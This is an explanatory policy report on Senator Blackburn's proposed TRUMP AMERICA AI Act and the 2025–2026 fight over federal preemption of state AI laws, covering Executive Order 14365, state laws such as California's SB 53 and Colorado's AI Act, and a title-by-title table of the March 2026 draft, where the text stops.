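# Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and the federal override of state AI laws

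## State AI laws and the fight over a federal override, to November 2025

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a single federal law on artificial intelligence proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She published an outline on 19 December 2025 and a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. The draft runs to nearly 300 pages and, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), would put a "duty of care" on AI developers and end legal protections for websites that host users' posts. Her press release for the outline, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the aim as "one rulebook" in place of a patchwork of state laws. But the last title of the March draft preempts no "generally applicable law", and there is dispute over how much state law that phrase would spare.

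In the spring of 2025, before Blackburn proposed her bill, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Blackburn helped defeat it.

### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even where state law conflicts with it. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the override. A Duke University guide (2022) divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. Field preemption applies when federal rules are so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules of their own. Conflict preemption displaces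 only the state rules that clash with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state rule would obstruct the federal purpose.

The minimum wage illustrates these ideas. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and California requires more than twice that. Both laws are valid because the federal figure is a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. The federal statute also has a savings clause, a provision listing the other laws it leaves untouched, which include higher state minimums. If Congress had set a ceiling instead, $7.25 would be the most any state could require, and California's rate would be invalid. A state law that capped pay at $6 would be invalid even now, because no employer could obey both it and the federal minimum. And if Congress regulated pay so thoroughly that courts found the whole field closed to the states, a state could not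 add even a harmless rule about payslips.

Duke University's guide notes that the wording of a savings clause matters a great deal, but the wording does not fully determine which state laws survive. In the 2019 edition of its primer, the Congressional Research Service warned Congress that courts may find state laws impliedly preempted even when those laws lie outside the terms of a preemption clause. A bill can therefore displace more state law than its sponsor lists, and nobody knows exactly how much until judges rule.

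A discussion draft is bill text that a member of Congress circulates for comment. It has no bill number, has not been assigned to a committee, and does not override any state law. For it to become law, the sponsor must first introduce it. A committee then normally examines and amends it, the Senate and the House must pass identical text, and the president must sign it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, which in practice means support from both parties.

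Reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills, avoids that hurdle because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Members can also get around the hurdle by attaching unrelated measures to bills that Congress can be relied on to pass, especially the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Opponents of state AI regulation tried both routes in 2025.

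### The state laws at issue

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and close to 1,000 proposals pending. Most are narrow. Four laws, from Colorado, California, Texas and Tennessee, show how widely they differ.

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the most ambitious state AI law, but it never took effect. It would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, those that weigh heavily in decisions about such things as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care and complete yearly impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that they could agree only to move the start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI,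 then sued, the US Justice Department intervened, and a federal court issued an injunction, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*.

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It mostly requires companies to inform people. A company must give notice when it uses automated technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone. If the decision goes against that person, the company must explain in plain language what part the technology played and how to exercise the right to correct wrong data. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced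 by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit might delay the start. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date, so neither the old law nor the new one is in force as of December 2026.

California addressed a different problem, the risk that the most powerful models could cause a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law applies to developers of "frontier" models, those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic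 risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety thresholds, but a large developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

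SB 53 also allows for federal action. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. No comprehensive federal standard has arrived, and the California model has spread. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment. California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards, compulsory outside testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to act on these recommendations.

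Texas chose a lighter law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and focuses mainly on intent. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal outcome alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and companies first get 60 days to fix a violation. Texas legislators meet in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so they have not had a regular opportunity to amend it since.

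Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act is the state AI law that most directly affects Blackburn's constituents, including Nashville's musicians. It took effect on 1 July 2024. Tennessee already gave people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, and the act extended that right to their voice, including simulations of it. It also creates liability for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

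### One national rule, or many state ones

The constitutional argument for a national rule starts from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, since a model trained in one state serves users in all of them. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and concluded that the country could not have a patchwork of 50 regimes.

The practical argument is about cost, and the rules that start in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027 support it. Suppose a company rents out apartments in both states and screens applicants with software. According to Zweifel-Keegan's comparison, California's rules apply only if the company is large (the revenue test is about $28 million a year) or handles a lot of personal data, and only if the software decides without real human involvement. They don't apply if a trained employee reviews each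 result and has the authority to change it. Colorado's law applies even with such an employee, whatever the size of the company, if the software's score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Where both sets of rules apply, the required notices also differ. California requires a detailed notice, including how to opt out, by the time the company collects the data. Colorado allows a short public notice at first and requires the details only for applicants the company rejects.

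Differences like these add up to a real expense across dozens of states and a few hundred products, and small firms have fewer lawyers to handle them. The size of that expense is less clear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses, and that the final rules would come out only shortly before companies had to obey them. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that some in the industry feared the original Colorado act would drive technology companies away from the state.

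California's own legislature accepts part of this reasoning. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But the state replaced those rules with its own statute. Congress had no comprehensive AI law to replace the states' laws, and the main argument for state action starts from that gap. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom justified the law partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

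Another argument for state laws is that they can serve as a testing ground. GovAI's study argues that California's experience with incident reports and published frameworks can give federal lawmakers evidence they would otherwise lack. Colorado's experience partly supports this, because legislators there found their first law unworkable and rewrote it before it took effect. But they took two years to do so, during which companies had to prepare for a law that never came into force.

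Supporters of an override are right that complying with fifty sets of AI rules costs more than complying with one, but their opponents are also right that a single federal regime with no rules in it protects nobody. Republicans were divided in 2025 over whether Congress should override the state laws before it had written a federal one.

### The moratorium

House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that President Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". Section 43201(c) would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have covered existing and future laws, and the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* listed hiring, housing and government benefits among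 the subjects affected. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI and comparable technologies the same way. The House passed the package on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

The package was a reconciliation bill, so a bare ban on state laws was vulnerable in the Senate, and even Moreno told Fortune he was unsure it could get through. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under his text, which the committee released on 5 June, states would have to hold off on regulating AI if they wanted a share of $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for extending internet access.

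Accounts of how much money was at stake differ widely. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version would have barred states that regulated AI only from a new $500 million appropriation. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, maintained that revised language of 25 June still put $42 billion in BEAD funding at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. That is roughly the whole program, so Cantwell's reading assumes that the condition reached money Congress had already provided. Few governors would have given up their share of $42 billion to keep an AI law, though a large state could have done without its share of $500 million.

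Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) named Microsoft and Meta among the companies that made the moratorium a priority, and Michael Kratsios and David Sacks as the White House technology advisers behind it. The opposition was broader and bipartisan, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Blackburn was already opposed. On 18 June she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee in an online discussion of how the moratorium might harm consumers.

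Then, over the last weekend of June, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz. It cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that these included laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and deceptive practices. Cruz said the deal also protected artists. Critics argued that, under a condition in the text, the pause would still catch any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Almost any strict law burdens the companies it regulates, so on this reading a child-safety law might have lost its exemption because it was strict.

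Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. On the evening of Monday 30 June, she and Cantwell, with Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted an amendment to remove the moratorium, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate agreed to the amendment by 99 votes to 1. The session ran past midnight, so Cantwell's press release says the vote happened "tonight", but the legislative record in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) dates it to 1 July.

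The Senate was less united against preemption than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to strike his own provision after the compromise collapsed, which he blamed on "outside interests". He also said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement". The only vote to keep the moratorium came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill. Many of the 99 had lost their chance to pass preemption in this bill and had no reason to cast a losing vote for it.

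Blackburn did not oppose preemption as such. In her statement on leaving the deal, reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting their residents until it had passed preemptive federal laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a law on online privacy. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she had long sponsored, would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors.

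She was blunter on the Senate floor that morning, saying that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and listing other bills it had failed to pass. These included the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right to control computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance, much as the ELVIS Act does in Tennessee, and the COPIED Act, on marking where digital content comes from. She pointed out that the states had passed laws of this kind. Her charge was a little too sweeping, since Congress had passed a law that spring against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. But she was right that there was no new federal law on privacy, children's safety or digital copies of artists to take over from the states' laws.

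In her December 2025 press release, Blackburn called the approach she rejected "AI amnesty", meaning that companies would have escaped state AI laws for years under the moratorium while Congress wrote no equivalent duties. The maker of a voice-cloning tool, for example, might not have had to comply with the ELVIS Act or any federal counterpart. Blackburn would give up state authority in exchange for federal protections for children, creators and privacy. The weekend deal complicates that account, because for a few hours she was willing to accept exemptions for state laws instead of the federal statutes.

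Supporters of federal preemption tried again after their defeat in July. On 16 September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which combined a temporary moratorium on certain state laws with a call for a federal plan. In November supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. On 25 November *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General, 2025) announced that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose preemption, arguing that states needed to be free to respond to new risks, especially to children. Congressional negotiators left preemption out of the final defense bill in early December, and on 11 December Trump issued an executive order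 against the state laws.

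## December 2025: Trump's executive order and Blackburn's first outline

Executive Order 14365 is just under 1,400 words long and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". Until Congress passed one, his administration would act against the state laws he considered most excessive. He argued that companies, especially start-ups, struggle to follow fifty sets of rules, that some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, though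 most of these were only proposals.

Trump named only one state law, Colorado's. He argued that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) compared the order with a draft that leaked in November. The draft had also attacked California's SB 53 and dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk from AI as "purely speculative", but the signed order mentions neither.

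### What the order told agencies to do

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, the evaluation had to cover laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. The task force can pick its targets from the laws identified, and states with those laws can lose federal money.

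Some of that money comes from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in June. States with listed laws would lose their "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allows. Bullock gives an estimate of more than $21 billion for these funds, about half of the program. This was a harsher threat than the last version of the moratorium. By Bullock's account, that version would have put a state's BEAD money at risk only if the state accepted a share of the new $500 million, whereas under the order a state could lose money for having a listed AI law.

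Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, which are those the agency has some choice over. Agencies were to decide whether they could limit these grants to states that either pass no conflicting AI laws or sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant lasts. Discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments. Bullock expects that agencies won't be able to attach these conditions to most of the grants, because Congress did not create them with AI laws in mind.

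The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telecommunications, to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC had to start within 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list. The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, 90 days from the date of the order to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

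Finally, Trump asked two of his advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to write a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state AI laws. Section 8 of the order contains some exceptions. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- data centers and computing infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits;
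- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

These exceptions apply only to the recommendation. As Bullock points out, the task force could still sue over a state's child-safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of it. Some conservative commentators replied that officials would use their discretion to leave such laws alone. Bullock doubts that a blanket policy of doing so would work, because states could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety laws.

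### Why an order cannot displace state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. It can have the force of law only where the president draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) concludes that he has no such power to preempt state AI rules. Before Trump signed the order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote in a post quoted by Michigan Public (2025) that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", although Congress could in theory do so. The order relies on courts, regulators and grant conditions rather than claiming to preempt anything by itself, and each of these has legal problems.

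In court, the task force's main argument would rest on the Commerce Clause. Judges read this clause as limiting the states even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally do not violate it unless they deliberately favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. Even the argument's supporters mostly admit that the AI laws they dislike don't do this. Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University told Axios (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025) that it was "difficult" to see discrimination as the purpose of laws about public safety, consumer protection and bias.

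Supporters of the argument prefer a case from 1970, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, which lets courts strike down even an impartial law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, purely to help its own growers. An AI safety law has a much more important purpose. To strike one down, a court would have to decide that its benefits were too small to justify its burden on commerce, and Bullock thinks judges would leave that decision to the legislature.

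The two regulators have even weaker legal authority to override state laws. The FCC's powers come from the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, studied this route and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility". An FTC policy statement generally cannot preempt state law. The theory behind this one also fits Colorado's original act badly, because the act covered only "unlawful" discrimination and did not require any model to produce a false answer.

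The funding conditions are the most serious threat to the states, although they too may be illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* describes a similar dispute from Trump's first term, when he ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that order unconstitutional because Congress had not given the president power to add conditions to federal grants. Congress set a formula for dividing the BEAD money and did not tell the Commerce Department to withhold it over AI laws. But the department's decisions are unusually hard to challenge, because in suits brought under the BEAD statute, courts can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

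Bullock said "no one knows for sure" whether the department could lawfully withhold the money. A state that eventually won might still wait years for its funds, which could be enough to deter a poor rural state from passing an AI law. California and New York could more easily do without the money. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* advised businesses to plan to keep complying with state AI laws. Many legislatures were not deterred, and in June 2026 ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

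Given these weaknesses, Blackburn could have meant any of three things by "codifying" the order. A president can revoke an executive order, so Congress could make the task force, the list and the funding conditions permanent by writing them into statute. It could also give the agencies the powers they lack, for example by authorizing the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money over AI laws. Or it could pass the national standard that Trump asked for and preempt state laws directly, which would leave little need for the task force or the list.

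### The outline of 19 December

Blackburn published her outline eight days after the order. It was a five-page summary without any bill text, and she promised to introduce the bill "in the new year". Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* is one of several accounts that wrongly say she "introduced" the act in December 2025. Lawyers and commentators discussed the summary in January. The bill text came out on 18 March, but she had still not introduced it by then.

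On the day she released the text, Blackburn told a Senate hearing that "the president asked me to take a shot at drafting this" as a starting point for discussion, Roll Call reported. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had been working with the White House on the bill. But the order had called for a recommendation from Sacks and Kratsios, and her bill was separate from it.

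#### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

The outline, Senator Marsha Blackburn's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence*, would expressly preempt state law in only two of its 26 sections. The more important is Section 4, which covers companies that develop the most powerful models. "Large frontier developers" would have to write and carry out protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports about their frontier models, and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would also set up an anonymous channel for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would review these rules each year and recommend updates. In return, states could no longer regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

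This was close to a federal version of California's SB 53, which already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Developers would have sent their reports to the federal government instead of California. LawAI describes New York's RAISE Act as imposing similar transparency and reporting duties.

The outline has too little detail to tell how strict the federal rules would have been. Unlike SB 53, Section 4 as summarized sets no reporting deadline or penalty, and the outline does not define a "large" developer. Even weak federal rules would have displaced stronger state ones, because they would have set a ceiling on state regulation rather than a floor. For instance, California very likely could not have adopted the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's administration recommended in November 2026.

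The outline left some safety testing to the companies, but Section 9 would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program and bar them from deploying a system until they had met the program's requirements. SB 53 requires no comparable test before release.

#### Training data and digital replicas

For most other AI developers, Section 18 would have been the biggest change. It would have required companies to get a person's explicit consent before using that person's "covered data" to train AI, and given people a federal right to sue companies that didn't. Covered data included copyrighted works, browsing history, location data, biometrics and any information that identifies someone. Plaintiffs who won could collect statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the exact loss, as well as punitive damages and attorney fees. Companies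 could not use their terms of service to force these claims into private arbitration or rule out class actions.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million public web pages, many of which include people's names. Under Section 18 as summarized, the developer might need consent from all of those people and from the text's copyright owners. One class action could then combine a very large number of small claims. Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* called this perhaps the most economically destructive part of the outline and argued that only the largest companies could afford the licenses. The size of the problem would depend on exceptions, and the outline mentions none for public material.

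Section 21 would have made licenses easier to get. Rival copyright owners who set a common price normally risk an automatic violation of antitrust law. The outline proposed a limited safe harbor so that musicians or publishers could license their works to AI companies as a group. The group would have to offer all AI developers access on nondiscriminatory terms, and arbitrators would settle price disputes. Owners could still make their own deals or withdraw. This might have worked for songs, since a developer could deal with a few organizations instead of thousands of songwriters. It would not have helped with browsing history or location data, which the section does not cover.

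The other express preemption, in Section 19, concerns digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a real person's voice or appearance. Anyone who produced an unauthorized replica of a person in a performance would be liable, as would a platform that hosted one knowing it was unauthorized. The section includes exceptions for speech that the First Amendment protects. It would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas, but the outline does not specify what it would leave in place.

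Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers some distributors of voice-cloning software, but the outline mentions only the people who produce replicas and the platforms that host them. If the federal law had overridden the ELVIS Act without covering those distributors, Nashville's musicians would have lost part of the protection that Blackburn had praised in June.

#### The savings clause

Under Section 24, the act would not preempt any "generally applicable law", including common law (judge-made law, such as negligence) and "sectoral governance", which presumably means rules for particular industries. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption. He was certain only that it is supposed to describe laws that do not single out AI. SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it imposes duties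 specifically on AI companies.

It is less clear whether Section 24 would preserve the ELVIS Act. The act forbids copying a voice without authorization by any technology, but Tennessee passed it because of AI. If a court found it generally applicable, Section 24 would preserve a law that Section 19 seems meant to displace. Courts often follow the more specific provision when two conflict, which would favor preemption, but the outcome would depend on the bill's wording, which did not yet exist.

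Section 24 lists laws that the act leaves alone, but a state law that fails the test would still stand unless another part of the act displaced it. A state law about AI in hiring, for example, is not generally applicable, but it does not concern catastrophic risk or digital replicas, so it would stand unless a court found that it conflicted with one of the new federal rules.

#### Chips, large platforms and the rest

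Section 22 would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American businesses before exporting them to China or other "countries of concern", but it would not have banned the exports.

Section 23 has little to do with AI. It applies to platforms whose subscribers or monthly users in the United States equal at least 34% of the population, or about 115 million people. These platforms would have to make their services work with competitors' services, and could not steer users toward their own products or use business customers' data to compete with those customers. They also could not distribute sexual material "harmful to minors". Brown (2025), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad*, objected that people like some of this steering, such as the map Google shows when they search for a restaurant. She also warned that states have used the phrase "harmful to minors" broadly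 enough to cover written erotica and stories about gay characters. Because the ban as summarized is not limited to minors' accounts, it could have kept adults from seeing such material too.

Much of the rest came from older bills or older arguments about technology companies. Blackburn included her Kids Online Safety Act, a duty of care for AI developers, provisions allowing lawsuits over defective AI systems, and a narrower version of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In March she replaced the narrower version with a full repeal that would take effect after two years. The December outline also included a fund to build housing for veterans and middle-class workers.

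### What commentators made of it

The fullest analysis in January came from Loring and Ryan (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jones Walker. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, they found that the outline's most striking feature was how much regulation it contained despite its deregulatory purpose. Trump had called for a minimally burdensome standard, but Blackburn proposed a duty of care, compulsory federal evaluation before deployment, regular bias audits and detailed public records of training data. A developer could face action over the same conduct from the FTC, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Loring and Ryan warned companies not to expect lower costs, because equally demanding federal duties might replace the state ones.

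They were right about the gap, but they understated it. They wrote that preemption would spare companies from tracking several states' rules, although by their own account it covered only catastrophic risk and, "largely", digital replicas. A company that screens tenants with software in Colorado and California would still have had to follow both states' rules. If its software counted as high-risk, the outline would have added a federal bias audit.

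Critics who favor light regulation reached a similar view by looking at the outline's individual parts. In Techdirt's *Marsha Blackburn Bundles Every Bad Tech Bill Into One*, Mike Masnick called it an "internet policy overhaul masquerading as AI legislation". He feared that the duty of care would let people sue whenever someone involved in a harm had used an AI tool, and that only a few giant companies could then afford to offer AI. This objection fits Section 10, which expressly allows private lawsuits, better than the duty of care in Section 3, for which the outline mentions only FTC rules. Masnick also called the bill an attempt to "block states from regulating AI", but the line he quoted covers only catastrophic risk.

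The Consumer Choice Center wanted a clear preemptive standard with narrow rules against actual harms, and thought the outline directly contradicted Trump's AI policy. According to Loring and Ryan, progressive groups also objected, because they feared losing state consumer protections.

The two supporters named in Senator Marsha Blackburn's press release praised different things. The legal activist Mike Davis welcomed an end to the "50-state patchwork", while Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted an enforceable federal standard to stop "tech bros" from exploiting Americans. The outline supports Bannon's reading much more than Davis's.

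### Did the outline codify the order?

The table compares the order's main instructions and its stated policy with the outline.

| Executive order | December outline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to challenge state AI laws (Sec. 3) | Nothing | Absent |
| List of "onerous" state laws (Sec. 4) | Nothing | Absent |
| Conditions on broadband funds and other grants (Sec. 5) | Nothing | Absent |
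| FCC to consider a disclosure standard that preempts state laws (Sec. 6) | Transparency reports and reporting to Homeland Security, with preemption (Sec. 4) | Matched in substance, through a different agency |
| FTC statement against state laws that require changes to truthful outputs (Sec. 7) | No such statement, but compulsory bias audits (Sec. 11) | Absent, and in tension with the order |
| Recommendation for a uniform framework that preempts conflicting state laws (Sec. 8) | Preemption on catastrophic risk and, "largely", on digital replicas (Secs. 4 and 19) | Partly matched |
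| No proposal to preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or governments' own use of AI (Sec. 8) | No express preemption on these subjects | Matched |
| "Minimally burdensome" national policy (Sec. 2) | Consent for training data, evaluation before deployment, a duty of care and more (Secs. 18, 9 and 3) | Contradicted |

Blackburn's best evidence for her claim is in the order's opening section, where Trump wrote that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and keep communities safe. Her press release promised to protect the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. The two lists match almost exactly, with conservatives in place of censorship. She adopted the goals Trump set for Congress but proposed far more regulation to reach them than "minimally burdensome" suggests.

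The executive order and the outline differ on discrimination. Trump objected to Colorado's act because he thought a ban on unequal results could distort models' output. Section 11 of the outline would have required regular bias evaluations of high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment and education, to prevent discrimination based on protected characteristics. Blackburn added political affiliation to those characteristics and presented the section as a defense of conservatives. An employer would still have had to check its hiring software for bias by race or sex, much as under the Colorado act. The outline did not specify whether the employer would also have had to change the software's results.

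Leaving out the task force and the funding conditions is easier to defend. If Congress preempts a state law directly, a company can rely on the federal statute in court, and the government does not need to pressure the state. But this works only for the subjects that Congress preempts. Section 4 would have overridden the main provisions of SB 53, a law that the White House had removed from its draft order. The outline did not expressly override Colorado's AI Act, the one state law that Trump had named.

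## The March 2026 draft: how much state law it would override

Senator Marsha Blackburn's 291-page draft, released on 18 March 2026, would expressly override less state law than her December outline. She still promised "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. None of the draft's 17 titles stops states from regulating AI in general. Titles IV, VII and XII would override particular kinds of state law, Title V has a clause that only protects state law, and the final title has a savings clause that takes priority over the rest of the act.

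### The 17 titles

Blackburn built most of the draft from older bills. Each bill had its own rule on state law, or none, so how much state law the draft would preempt varies by title. In the table, "no clause" means a title has no provision on preempting state law.

| Title | Subject | Where it comes from | Relation to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Duty of care for chatbot developers | No named bill; wording close to the Kids Online Safety Act | No clause |
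| II | Reports on jobs lost or created through AI | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | No clause |
| III | Repeal of Section 230 | Sunset Section 230 Act | No clause, but the repeal removes a federal limit on state lawsuits |
| IV | Children's safety on platforms; choice of feed | Kids Online Safety Act; Filter Bubble Transparency Act | Preempts conflicting laws only; states may protect minors more (Sec. 441) |
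| V | Age checks for chatbots; no AI companions for minors | GUARD Act | Leaves equally protective state laws alone (Sec. 505(e)) |
| VI | Federal evaluation of advanced AI systems | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No clause |
| VII | Liability of developers and deployers | AI LEAD Act | Preempts conflicting laws only (Sec. 734) |
| VIII | Audits for political bias | No named bill | No clause |
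| IX | Standards, test facilities and research | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | No preemption section; mainly instructs federal agencies |
| X | Shared computing for researchers | CREATE AI Act | No preemption section; mainly instructs federal agencies |
| XI | Electricity costs of data centers | Ratepayer Protection Pledge by AI companies | No clause; operators negotiate rates with utilities and states |
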